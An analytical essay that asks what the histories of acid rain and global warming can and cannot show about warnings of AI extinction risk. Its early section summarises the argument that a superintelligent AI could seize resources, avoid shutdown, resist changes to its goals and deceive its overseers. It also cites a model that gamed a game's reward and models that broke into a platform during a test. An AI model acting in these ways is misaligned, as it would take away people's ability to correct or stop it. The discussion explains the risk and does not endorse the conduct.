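# Comparing AI risk with climate change and acid rain: what the comparison shows and where it misleads

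## What is being compared, and how to test a comparison

Some AI researchers warn that superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking, could kill or disempower humanity. People on every side of the dispute compare this warning with earlier environmental warnings, especially about global warming and acid rain. In both cases, scientists described harm from burning fuel, and a long political fight over regulation followed. Enough time has passed to check their predictions. Nobody can yet check predictions about superintelligence, which does not exist, so people look to the older cases for guidance.

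### The warnings of September 2026

A burst of such comparisons followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He left on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that the post had more than 125 million views, and that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested.

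More senior people publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave about 50%, according to the science magazine Nautilus. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea.

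The warnings concern future systems. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN current models carry no risk of extinction and can at worst hack into things and damage infrastructure. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Two months earlier, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coxon called such events "warning shots", meaning limited incidents that show a larger danger is real.

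Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* pointed out that none of this was new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and in 2023 hundreds of experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement on extinction from AI. The statement listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention climate change.

Commentators soon compared AI with other dangers. Within three days Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, had listed it with asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. A week later the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, described two "apocalyptic sensibilities" among scientifically literate people, one about warming and one about AI. He found it peculiar that the two groups hardly overlap or talk to each other, and suspected that this had helped give the first a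 left-of-centre reputation and the second a right-libertarian one. Lind (2026) chose a more recent scare for the headline *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. A scholarly chapter, *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, lists acid rain with the pesticide DDT, the ozone hole and Chernobyl among the disasters that changed how people govern dangerous activities.

### Three uses of the comparison

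People draw three quite different conclusions from these older cases, and each needs its own evidence.

The false-alarm argument holds that earlier alarms came to nothing, so the alarm about AI probably will too. The political scientist John Mueller made this argument ten days after Coxon resigned, in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He recalled confident predictions of civilisation-ending wars that never came, and described AI as the worry that remained once fears of Japan, China and terrorism had subsided. *No sooner have you prepared for one apocalypse than another one arrives* (2026), a column in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, gives a version that includes climate. The columnist had spent the summer reading increasingly certain articles about death from heat, but when the evenings cooled, the "Silicon Valley exiles" took over with warnings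 of another way everyone could die. The column is more a complaint about the public mood than an argument, and its author rejects the label of climate denier, but a reader could easily conclude from it that both fears are equally empty.

In the vindicated-warning argument, the same history supports the opposite conclusion, that people should heed scientists' warnings about AI because their earlier warnings were right. Some time before the resignation, the historian Rutger Bregman made this case in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. He described how climate deniers retreated from one position to the next (no warming, then warming that humans didn't cause, then human-caused warming that wasn't so bad) and accused his fellow progressives of retreating in the same way about AI. After Coxon's post, Common Dreams' *Trump, Nukes, AI, and Civilizational Suicide* cited the NASA scientist James Hansen's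 1988 testimony to the US Congress that the greenhouse effect had arrived, and objected to people who dismiss the AI fears as one more "chicken-little" story.

The policy-lesson argument holds that remedies that worked or failed against pollution will work or fail for AI. The journalist Chico Harlan came close to it in an article that ran in Malaysia's The Star as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). Harlan credited the annual climate summits with real results, since projected warming has fallen from as much as 4°C to 2.6°C under current policies and trends. That looks like a reason to hold summits on AI, but Harlan also gave a reason for caution. Solar power and electric cars are already proven ways to cut emissions, while nobody yet has a proven way to keep a superintelligence under control.

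A person can accept one of these arguments and reject another. For example, someone may think Hansen was right about warming, Coxon is wrong about AI, and a treaty would help with both. A single text can also combine these arguments. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian version of a New York Times essay, treats climate, Covid and AI as a series of existential panics, but acknowledges that early climate scientists forecast temperatures fairly accurately decades ahead.

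Much of the writing from that autumn ranks the two dangers without making any of these kinds of argument. The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) put AI first, four days before Coxon resigned. In November, *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, by Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four colleagues (2026), called the chance of an AI apocalypse minuscule and climate change the real existential risk. Ranking the dangers this way involves no inference about AI from the history of pollution, so it requires direct evidence about each danger.

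### What the dangers are

People disagree about how to rank these risks partly because they use terms imprecisely. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could still recover. The Spectator Australia cites the World Health Organization's estimate that climate change will kill an extra quarter of a million people a year, which is catastrophic by this definition but not existential. Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy whom Harlan quotes, calls climate change an existential threat because it is already killing people. Her facts are compatible with the magazine's, but she uses "existential" in a different sense from the one defined here.

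Forecasts about AI also depend on which of the two a forecaster has in mind. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes a study of 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts. The study gave a 2.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the population by the end of the century, and a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction. Irving's figure for extinction is more than a hundred times as large. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that such a wide spread suggests the forecasts contain little information about the world. At the least, no single figure can serve as the agreed size of the risk, as a temperature projection can for warming.

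The basic case for extinction risk has four steps. First, companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed, perhaps by having AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Second, developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend. Nautilus gives the example of an OpenAI model, trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, that circled endlessly to hit bonus targets and never finished a race. Third, gaining resources, avoiding shutdown and resisting a change of goals are useful for almost any goal. Fourth, a system much more capable than people could do these things even if people tried to stop it, and they might not notice in time to switch it off, especially if it deceived them. The system could then kill everyone by attacking them or by taking over the infrastructure and resources they depend on for food and medicine. The argument does not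 require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

Critics mostly attack the first step. Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that nobody has a precise route to human-level AI, that progress could stall for want of better hardware, data or ideas, and that writing code is a long way from inventing a greater intelligence. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" and that an escaped virus worries him much more. Possible bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt any particular date, but a weaker reason to think the probability is minuscule, because someone who doesn't know the route doesn't know that it is long. Tests on existing models give some support to the second and third steps. The fourth has not been tested directly because it concerns a system that nobody has built.

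The basic chemistry and physics of climate change and acid rain take only a few sentences to explain. Acid rain forms from two kinds of gas. The sulphur in coal and oil burns to sulphur dioxide, and the heat of engines and furnaces makes nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides. In the air these gases turn into sulphuric and nitric acid, which fall in rain, snow and dust, often hundreds of kilometres from the chimney. Clean rain is slightly acid, with a pH of about 5.6. The pH scale is logarithmic, so rain at 4.6 is ten times as acid. Where soils and lakes have little limestone to neutralise the acid, it builds up and releases aluminium from the soil, and the aluminium poisons fish.

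Carbon dioxide causes harm by trapping heat. Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of that radiation and sends some of it back down. With more carbon dioxide in the air, less heat escapes to space, and the planet warms until outgoing heat again balances incoming sunlight.

### How to test an analogy

All three uses of the comparison are arguments by analogy, and such arguments share a form:

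- The known case has certain features, and it also had a certain outcome.
- The new case has the same features.
- So the new case will probably have the same outcome.

Here the known case is acid rain or global warming, and the new case is superintelligence. In the false-alarm argument, the inferred outcome is that the harm never comes; in the vindicated-warning argument, it is that the warning proves true; and in the policy-lesson argument, it is that some measure succeeds or fails.

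The strength of an argument from comparison depends on whether the two cases share the features that produced the outcome in the known case. A long list of resemblances is not enough, because any two public alarms will involve experts, frightening headlines, industries with money at stake and governments that hesitate. To test the argument, one states the inferred outcome exactly, finds what caused it in the known case, and looks for the same cause in the new one. One also checks whether anything in the new case would stop that cause from working.

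Acid rain and global warming themselves make a simple trial, with acid rain as the known case and warming as the new one. Suppose someone concludes that because no country could end acid rain by itself, no country can end global warming by itself. For acid rain the reason was that the gases crossed borders before they did their damage, so a country downwind suffered from chimneys it did not control. Carbon dioxide crosses borders too, and in fact mixes through the whole atmosphere. The comparison passes. (It shows only that countries need each other's cuts, and gives no assurance that they will agree to make them.)

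The same comparison fails if the person concludes that global warming, like acid rain, will begin to ease soon after emissions fall. Rain becomes less acid quickly because sulphur and nitrogen compounds stay in the air for only days or weeks. A large part of any carbon dioxide emitted stays there for centuries, so lower emissions only slow its build-up, and the planet goes on warming until net emissions are close to zero. The two cases are as similar as they were in the previous paragraph, but this conclusion depends on how long the pollutant stays in the air, and they differ in that respect.

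The two arguments about alarms need a little more care because they draw conclusions about whether a warning is true. That doesn't depend on whether famous people repeat the warning or whether an earlier, unrelated one turned out to be false. A warning's reliability depends on how people arrived at it, including what they measured, whether others could check the mechanism, and how their previous forecasts fared. Comparing climate scientists with AI researchers can show how far to trust the AI researchers only if the two groups are similar in these respects.

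Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, doubts that analogies do much good here. In *Against Most, but Not All, AI Risk Analogies* (2024), he objected that people choose analogies selectively and that analogies create false impressions. Someone who expects disaster can liken AI to an invasive species, and someone who doesn't can liken it to a pocket calculator, without either of them learning anything about AI. An analogy can also mislead a listener. Someone who hears that AI is like global warming may imagine a slow danger that can be tracked by a measurement such as temperature, though the speaker said nothing about speed or measurement.

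The usual reply is that one can judge an analogy by the one similarity it is used to show. If a campaigner says that AI resembles global warming because companies take the profit while the public bears much of the risk, a critic has to dispute that claim, and pointing out that carbon dioxide has no goals does not do so. This reply answers the complaint about false pictures if the speaker names the similarity and the listener keeps to it, which is easier to expect of a reader than of a crowd. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about selective choice, because a campaigner can name a relevant feature and still pick the one past case in which it led to the preferred outcome. A fair test therefore also has to look for cases that had the feature and turned out differently.

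## Acid rain: what was predicted, what was done and what happened

Scientists made their main predictions about acid rain between 1967 and the mid-1980s. Governments in Europe and North America then sharply cut the pollution that causes it, and researchers have followed the results for decades. Some predictions were correct but the most famous one was wrong, so people can cite acid rain both as a false alarm and as a warning that proved right.

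### From Manchester to the 1979 treaty

The English chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in 1852 and named it twenty years later, but hardly anyone took notice. Between 1955 and 1963, the ecologist Eville Gorham worked out much of what causes acid rain and what it does to lakes. He called the response a "thundering silence". Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019), in *Acid rain and air pollution*, date the public alarm to October 1967, when the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published a newspaper article titled "An Insidious Chemical Warfare Among the Nations of Europe".

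Odén argued that sulphur from countries such as Britain, Germany and Poland was acidifying Scandinavian lakes and killing their fish. His evidence came largely from a network of stations that another Swede, Hans Egnér, had set up in 1947 to measure how much fertiliser crops get from the air. The network spread across Europe in the 1950s, and according to *A chronology of global air quality*, its records showed rain growing steadily more acid through the 1950s and 1960s. Many Swedes criticised Odén at first, but his colleagues' further analysis supported him.

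Other governments were harder to persuade. At the OECD, the club of industrial countries, most delegates thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that radioactive dust from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents. Eleven countries then measured how sulphur drifted across Western Europe, and in 1977 they concluded that every country's air contained a measurable amount of its neighbours' pollution. Tall chimneys had made acid rain worse. American power companies built more than 400 of them to meet local air standards, and the gases came down as acid tens or hundreds of miles away (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*).

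In a study for the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm, Swedish scientists forecast that half of Sweden's lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within 50 years if emissions continued on their trend.

Gorham and a colleague had found acid rain in North America by 1960. Schindler (1992), in *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border*, credits Gene Likens and colleagues with proving in 1972 that the problem was widespread, and two other researchers with documenting that year how fast it destroyed fish.

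In 1979 countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. It was a framework agreement, and the first agreed cuts came in 1985, when some of its members promised to reduce sulphur emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993. Negotiators later replaced the flat percentage with "critical loads". A critical load is the most acid a lake or soil can receive each year without expected harm, so it is lower in a granite district than in a limestone one. Governments could use maps of these loads and a computer model of costs to look for the cheapest set of cuts that protected a given area. By 2019 European sulphur dioxide emissions had fallen by 80% or more from their peak.

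### The German forests

Forests were a minor concern until 1980, when the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that acid was changing forest soils and releasing aluminium, which is toxic to tree roots. Ulrich had run long experiments in the Solling hills of West Germany, and he thought forests across Europe were in serious danger.

The press went much further. The science writer Matt Ridley (2012) collected the headlines in an article for Wired. In November 1981 Der Spiegel announced on its cover that the forest was dying, and its rival Stern declared a third of Germany's forests dead or dying. Ridley also quotes Ulrich as saying it was already too late to save them. The press across Europe covered *Waldsterben*, or forest death, with many photographs from the "Black Triangle", where Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia met and power stations burned high-sulphur brown coal.

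There was already some reason to doubt that acid rain was harming forests. A large Norwegian research programme that ended in 1980 had linked it to serious losses of salmon and trout, but had found no significant evidence of harm to Norway's forests. German inventories found thinning tree crowns, but researchers struggled to show that acid was the cause, or the only cause. West Germany still began cutting emissions almost at once. In Eastern Europe, emissions hardly fell until the communist governments and much of their industry collapsed around 1990.

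### NAPAP and its summaries

In 1980 the US Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, or NAPAP, which spent more than $500 million on research over ten years. In September 1987 NAPAP published an interim summary, which concluded that acid rain had damaged only a small fraction of American lakes and streams and that the damage was unlikely to get much worse. This suited the Reagan administration, which opposed expensive new controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Report on Acid Rain Hotly Disputed* reported that environmental groups attacked the summary as a distortion of the thousand or so papers behind it, but did not dispute the three volumes that set out the papers' findings.

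Much of the dispute was over the pH below which a lake should count as damaged. NAPAP's summary set the threshold at pH 5. Studies in Scandinavia, Canada and the United States had already found harm to living things below pH 6, which is a tenth as acidic as pH 5. Schindler and his Canadian colleagues had acidified a lake from pH 6.5 to 5.05 and found that this would eliminate about a third of its species, yet the lake would not have counted as damaged under NAPAP's threshold.

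NAPAP's director resigned, and soon afterwards one of its representatives retracted the summary before Congress. The final report of 1990 accepted the threshold of 6 and attributed 75% of the acidic streams and 47% of the acidic lakes in the eastern United States to acid rain. *No Pap* (1990), an article on the report in the libertarian magazine Reason, noted that the power industry was wrong to deny causing most of the acidification, but also that only 4% of the sampled lakes were acidic and that crops had suffered no detectable harm. According to the Bangor Daily News article *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster*, NAPAP's new director, James Mahoney, rejected both the view that acid rain was a "flat-out crisis" and the view that it was no problem at all.

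Schindler complained that the new executive summary again played down the findings underneath it. He was hardly neutral, since NAPAP had passed over much Canadian work, including his own. But the retraction and the change of threshold bear out his main criticism of the 1987 version. (How far industry and politicians fostered doubt about the science is a separate question.)

### The permit market

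In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act by 401 votes to 21 in the House and 89 to 11 in the Senate. The amendments created the first large emissions trading system, which sets a legal limit on total emissions and divides it into permits that polluters can buy and sell.

The government gave each power plant free permits, each allowing the emission of one ton of sulphur dioxide. Instruments measured the plant's emissions continuously, and its owner had to hold a permit for every ton or pay a fine of $2,000 for each ton not covered. If the plant emitted less than its permits allowed, the owner could sell the spare permits or save them for later years.

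Trading lowers the total cost because the plants that can remove sulphur most cheaply do more of the removal. Suppose one plant can remove it for $100 a ton and another for $500. If the law requires each to remove one ton, the total cost is $600. If the first plant instead removes two tons and sells its spare permit to the second for $300, the total cost falls to $200, and each owner is $200 better off. Total pollution is the same in both cases because the cap fixes it.

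The aim was to bring yearly emissions 10 million tons below their 1980 level. From 1995 the system covered the 263 dirtiest coal-burning units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the country, under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year. That was half of what such plants had emitted in 1980. The figures below up to 2010 come from Schmalensee and Stavins, the one for 2022 from EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024), and the last two, which cover only coal plants, from Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*. (EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.)

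| Year | Sulphur dioxide from US power plants (million tons) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 15.9 |
| 2004 | 10.2 |
| 2007 | 8.95 or less (long-term goal met) |
| 2010 | 5.1 |
| 2022 | 0.85 |
| 2024 (coal plants) | 0.60 |
| 2025 (coal plants) | 0.71 |

Emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though coal plants generated 25% more electricity. They rose by 18% in 2025, one of the largest increases in at least 25 years. Reilly's sources attribute the increase partly to growing demand for electricity, including from new computing centres, which led coal plants to run more. Emissions were still under a tenth of the old cap.

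Critics of the law had warned of costs as high as $5 billion a year. Schmalensee and Stavins put the actual cost at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. They also cite estimates that trading saved between 15% and 90% compared with rules that prescribe how each plant must cut its emissions. The range is wide because the estimated savings depend heavily on which alternative rules trading is compared with.

About two thirds of the early emission cuts came from the trading system and a third from cheaper rail freight. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1976 and 1980, for reasons unrelated to pollution, and the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest then fell by more than half. Many plants would have switched to this coal even without the trading system. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* attributes the later cuts partly to trends in the power industry.

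The permit market did not last. By the late 1990s officials knew that sulphur pollution was killing people and that the cap was too loose, but the 1990 law gave EPA no power to tighten it. The George W. Bush administration tried to tighten it through a separate rule, and the price of a permit rose above $1,200 in 2005 in anticipation. A court struck the rule down in 2008 because it let states keep polluting their neighbours as long as they bought permits. Its replacement allowed little trade between states, and by 2012 a permit sold for 56 cents. Emissions kept falling under the newer rules.

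### How the predictions turned out

Ridley's Wired article is the best-known argument that the threat of acid rain was exaggerated. He lists acid rain among fifty years of failed predictions of apocalypse. His main claims are that forests were never in decline, so the law did not save them; that regrowing forests probably did more than acid rain to acidify the lakes; and that acid rain was a "minor environmental nuisance somewhat abated".

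The claim about lakes is the weakest. Ridley cites a study that found little correlation between the acidity of rain and the acidity of lakes, but one would expect that, since lakes with and without limestone around them respond very differently to the same rain. The Irish Times' *What made the acid rain myth finally evaporate?* gives a fuller version of the rival theory, in which loggers made the soil and lakes of the north-eastern United States less acid by clearing the forests. On this account, the trees grew back after logging stopped in 1915, and the lakes returned to their natural, fishless state.

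Researchers were able to check that theory's prediction about timing. Some microscopic algae live only in water of a certain acidity, and their remains settle in the mud in layers that can be dated. The sediments showed that about 40% of lakes in New York's Adirondack mountains originally had a pH below 6, so the sceptics are right that some of these lakes were naturally acid. But most of those lakes became more acid during the twentieth century, and the timing fitted acid rain but not changes in land use. The study began at the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, so it's hard to dismiss as the work of campaigners.

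The lakes' response to cleaner air is further evidence against regrowing trees as the main cause. If they were, cutting sulphur should have made little difference. EPA's *Ecosystem Response* (2024) reports that between the early 1990s and 2022 the capacity to neutralise acid rose at 90% of the monitored Adirondack lakes and 77% of those in New England. Of some 11,000 lakes and streams studied in the eastern United States, 44% were receiving more acid than their critical load in 2000–2002, compared with 5% in 2020–2022.

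The prediction of acid lakes and lost fish came true, but some versions of it were exaggerated. Ridley recalls a claim that half of all American lakes were becoming dangerously acid, which is far more than NAPAP's 4%, even allowing for the choice of threshold. Acidification was also slower than scientists had expected, partly because emissions had begun to fall. The problem was worse in Canada, which had hundreds of thousands of acidified lakes by Schindler's account.

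Scientists were also too hopeful about recovery. Schindler expected lakes to recover even faster than NAPAP's models predicted. Rain quickly became cleaner, but soils had lost much of the calcium that neutralises acid, and in places they are still releasing sulphur stored over decades. In the central Appalachians, only 19% of monitored streams have regained neutralising capacity. Fish have recovered more slowly than water chemistry, and a researcher quoted in Northern Woodlands' *A Step in the Right Direction* called their response in the Adirondacks "varied and small". Northern European lakes are also turning brown, which *Global Change Reshapes Northern Lakes Towards Browner, More Nutrient‐Depleted and Nitrogen‐Limited Conditions* attributes partly to recovery from acid and partly to heavier rain.

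Ridley is mostly right about forests. NAPAP found no general or unusual decline of North American forests due to acid rain. Heinrich Spiecker, a German forest scientist, concluded that Europe's forests had been growing faster throughout the 1980s, when sulphur emissions were still near their peak. *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface* (Peterson and Shriner, 2004) reports that researchers familiar with the data widely agree that a long drought was the largest cause of the slow growth that had raised alarm. It adds that growth has since recovered and that little except rainfall has changed. The point about rainfall is weak because sulphur pollution had also fallen steeply by then. Spiecker's finding is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what happened after emissions were cut.

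The forecast that Germany's forests would die was therefore wrong in its strong form, but it had some basis. *Long-Term Monitored Norway Spruce Plots in the Ore Mountains* records dieback on more than 40,000 hectares along the border between Germany and what is now the Czech Republic in the 1970s and 1980s, the most severe forest damage from air pollution on record. Ridley's statement that there was no net loss of forest can still be true, because growth elsewhere offsets this dieback in the total. Acid also harmed particular species more slowly. It washed calcium out of the needles of red spruce, which made the trees more vulnerable to cold, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Acid Rain and Our Ecosystem* describes serious harm to sugar maples from the loss of calcium in the soil. Measurements of wood volume can miss this kind of damage because the nitrogen in acid rain also fertilises trees. But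 all this damage was local or gradual, whereas the public had heard that a third of the forest was already dead or dying.

A smaller prediction, that acid rain would damage buildings, came true. NAPAP's final report confirmed that acid rain erodes buildings and statues, and monitoring sites across Europe have recorded less corrosion as emissions fell. Nobody seems to have treated this damage as the main reason to act, and Schmalensee and Stavins do not list buildings in their estimate of the American programme's benefits.

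In 1990 some economists expected the law's benefits to roughly equal its costs, but later studies put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, including $50 billion to $100 billion for deaths avoided. Sulphur dioxide turns into sulphate particles smaller than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre, which people breathe deep into their lungs. Evidence that these particles cause deaths grew rapidly in the decade after the law passed. Schmalensee and Stavins write that health accounts for more than 95% of the benefits, though the figures in their own table come to about 90%. They put the benefit to ecosystems at only $0.5 billion, probably less than the programme cost, though at least one study found that the ecological benefits alone justified the cost.

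Scientists and campaigners were right that governments should cut sulphur, but they largely missed the best reason, which was human health. Schmalensee and Stavins call the health benefits completely unanticipated, which is a little too strong. The Swedish study of 1972 included an estimate of deaths from sulphur pollution, and NAPAP's final report mentioned a danger to some people from breathing acid particles. But concern about fish and trees drove the campaign and the treaties, and in Europe health became a main reason for policy only around 2000.

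This also undermines Ridley's summary of acid rain as a "minor nuisance". The phrase can't describe a pollutant whose removal was worth at least $50 billion a year in lives saved. It is an exaggeration, but not an absurd one, if one counts only lakes and forests in the United States. Ridley does not mention the deaths caused by the pollutant when he discusses acid rain, although much of the evidence was available by 2012.

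### What would have happened without the cuts

Some of these verdicts depend on what would have happened if emissions had not fallen, which nobody can observe. The Swedish forecast of 1972 covered the 50 years to 2022 and assumed that emissions would continue on their trend. They fell steeply instead, so counting acid lakes today can't show whether the forecast was right. A danger averted by action can look afterwards as if it had never been real, which people call the preparedness paradox.

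There is good evidence of what would have happened to lakes without emission cuts. Schindler's group added acid to a lake and worked out how many species it would lose. At Risdalsheia in Norway, researchers covered a whole catchment to study how it would recover under less acid rain. Together with the sediment records, these experiments make it very likely that continued emissions would have acidified more lakes and kept the damaged ones from recovering. They can't show how many, since that depends on how much coal people would have burned and how much sulphur it would have contained.

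The claim that German forests were already past saving did not depend on what governments did next, so its defenders can't invoke the preparedness paradox and credit emission cuts for its failure. That failure leaves open the more modest claim that several more decades of acid would have drained enough calcium from the soil to weaken forests over wide areas. The Ore Mountains show that enough sulphur can kill a forest, but the trees there were getting more than 200 kilograms per hectare a year at the peak, so they are a poor guide to the effects of lower doses elsewhere.

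Researchers also have to estimate the health gains, which they infer from statistical links between particles and death rates because they cannot identify the people who would have died. How much of the gain came from the 1990 law is even less certain, because switching to cheap western coal would have cut some of the sulphur emissions anyway, and later rules and changes in the power industry cut much of the rest. But even if the law produced only a tenth of the lowest estimate of the benefits, that would still be nearly three times its highest estimated cost.

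## Global warming: how the forecasts and the policies turned out

Forecasts of global warming are easier to check than forecasts of acid rain because governments did much less to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Emissions kept rising for decades after the first warnings, so the preparedness paradox hardly applies, and researchers can compare the old forecasts directly with the temperatures that followed.

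### The warnings from 1979 to 1990

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius suggested in 1896 that extra carbon dioxide in the air could change the climate. Nobody could show that the gas was building up until Charles Keeling began measuring it continuously in 1958. By the late 1970s computer models were forecasting substantial warming, and the US National Academy of Sciences asked a small group of scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, to judge how reliable the forecasts were.

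The Charney group met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1979. Its report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (National Academy of Sciences, 1979), estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The more realistic models gave between 2°C and 3.5°C, and the group widened the range to allow for processes that the models handled badly. The group also looked for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible, and found none.

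The estimate gave the amount of warming but not when it would occur. Oceans take up heat slowly, so emissions can continue for years before much warming appears. Verner Suomi, who chaired the National Research Council's Climate Research Board, therefore warned in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

Nobody can yet directly check the estimate of 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, because the level is only about 50% higher than before industrialization. But in 2021, after four decades of research, the IPCC (the UN's panel of climate scientists) still gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C.

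People could accept the estimate and still not act on it. The National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983) reprinted parts of the Charney report, but it found no case yet for moving away from fossil fuels and recommended more research.

Global warming reached a much larger public on 23 June 1988, during a drought and a heatwave, when James Hansen of NASA told a US Senate committee he was 99% certain that the warming trend was not a natural fluctuation. He also presented forecasts for three possible futures. Emissions grew fast in Scenario A and were cut drastically in Scenario C. Hansen and his co-authors called Scenario B, the middle one, "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

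Later that year the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists review published research, and governments approve the summaries. It issued its first assessment in 1990. Scientists at the oil company Exxon had given the company similar forecasts years earlier.

### Checking the models against the thermometer

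Hausfather, Drake and colleagues carried out the first systematic review of how past climate models had performed in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They collected 17 forecasts published between 1970 and 2001, including Hansen's three and those in the IPCC's first three assessments. For each one, they compared the forecast rise in global average temperature with the actual rise from the year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the forecast if that came sooner. A forecast passed if uncertainty in the figures could account for the difference.

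Ten of the 17 passed. Four had forecast too much warming and three too little.

A model can fail this test even if its physics is perfect, because modellers must first assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which depends on population, economic growth, technology and law. The researchers pointed out on the blog RealClimate that some of the old forecasts assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, while the true figure was about 414. In a reply to the study, the economist Ross McKitrick (2020), a frequent critic of climate models, also described emission forecasts as external to the climate model because they come from social and economic projections.

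Hausfather and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which asked how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing. Forcing is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the planet. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so they calculated:

warming implied by a doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

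Suppose a model forecast 1°C of warming from 2 watts of forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.8°C from 1.6 watts. The forecast was 25% too warm, but the formula gives 1.85°C for both the model and the world. So the model was right about how strongly the planet responds to forcing, and its error came from the assumed emissions.

On this second test, 14 of the 17 forecasts passed. Five that had failed the first test now passed, while one that had passed now failed. That forecast, from 1970, had got the temperature right because two errors cancelled out. Like several others of its decade, it left out the delay caused by the oceans, which made it too sensitive, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small.

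Critics have most often attacked Hansen's Scenario B. Judged on temperature alone, it was a poor forecast, projecting about 54% more warming than occurred. Forcing grew 27% faster in the scenario than in reality, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more halocarbons, which include the refrigerant gases that governments were phasing out to protect the ozone layer. After adjusting for this difference, the model's warming was still about a fifth too high, but that error is within the uncertainty of the test.

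The correction is fair to the physicists, but it doesn't make the whole forecast accurate. A senator who took Scenario B as the likely future would have expected 50% more warming than occurred, and policymakers have to deal with the actual temperature. The count of 14 also overstates the number of independent successes, since three of the 17 forecasts came from one paper by Hansen's group and two from another. The study tested only forecasts of global average temperature, so it gives no evidence about forecasts of storms, crops or deaths.

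Even so, all 17 forecasts did better than an assumption of no change. The earliest are the most impressive, because scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades, so the modellers were forecasting a reversal of that trend. One member of the study team worked at Hansen's old institute, but the team published all its data and code (RealClimate, 2019), so sceptics could redo the calculations.

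Warming has continued since the test ended in 2017. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 2024 was the hottest year on record, at about 1.55°C above the late-nineteenth-century level. Temperatures vary from year to year, and long-term warming is lower. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, published in October 2026, puts it at roughly 1.4°C and reports that scientists expect it to pass 1.5°C within a few years.

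### Forecasts of collapse

The IPCC's assessments describe harm that grows with temperature. They never forecast the imminent destruction of civilisation or whole countries, though many people remember predictions of that kind. UNEP likewise says in its latest summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), that each extra fraction of a degree, and each extra year of heat, raises the risk of devastating harm to people and of irreversible changes to ice sheets, coral and ocean currents.

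People often confuse a deadline for action with the predicted date of a disaster. In 1989 Noel Brown, a UNEP official, told the Associated Press that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if governments did not reverse global warming by 2000. People have since quoted this as a prediction that the nations would be gone by 2000. Even read correctly, Brown's claim was far more dramatic than the IPCC's first assessment a year later, which forecast about 65 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100.

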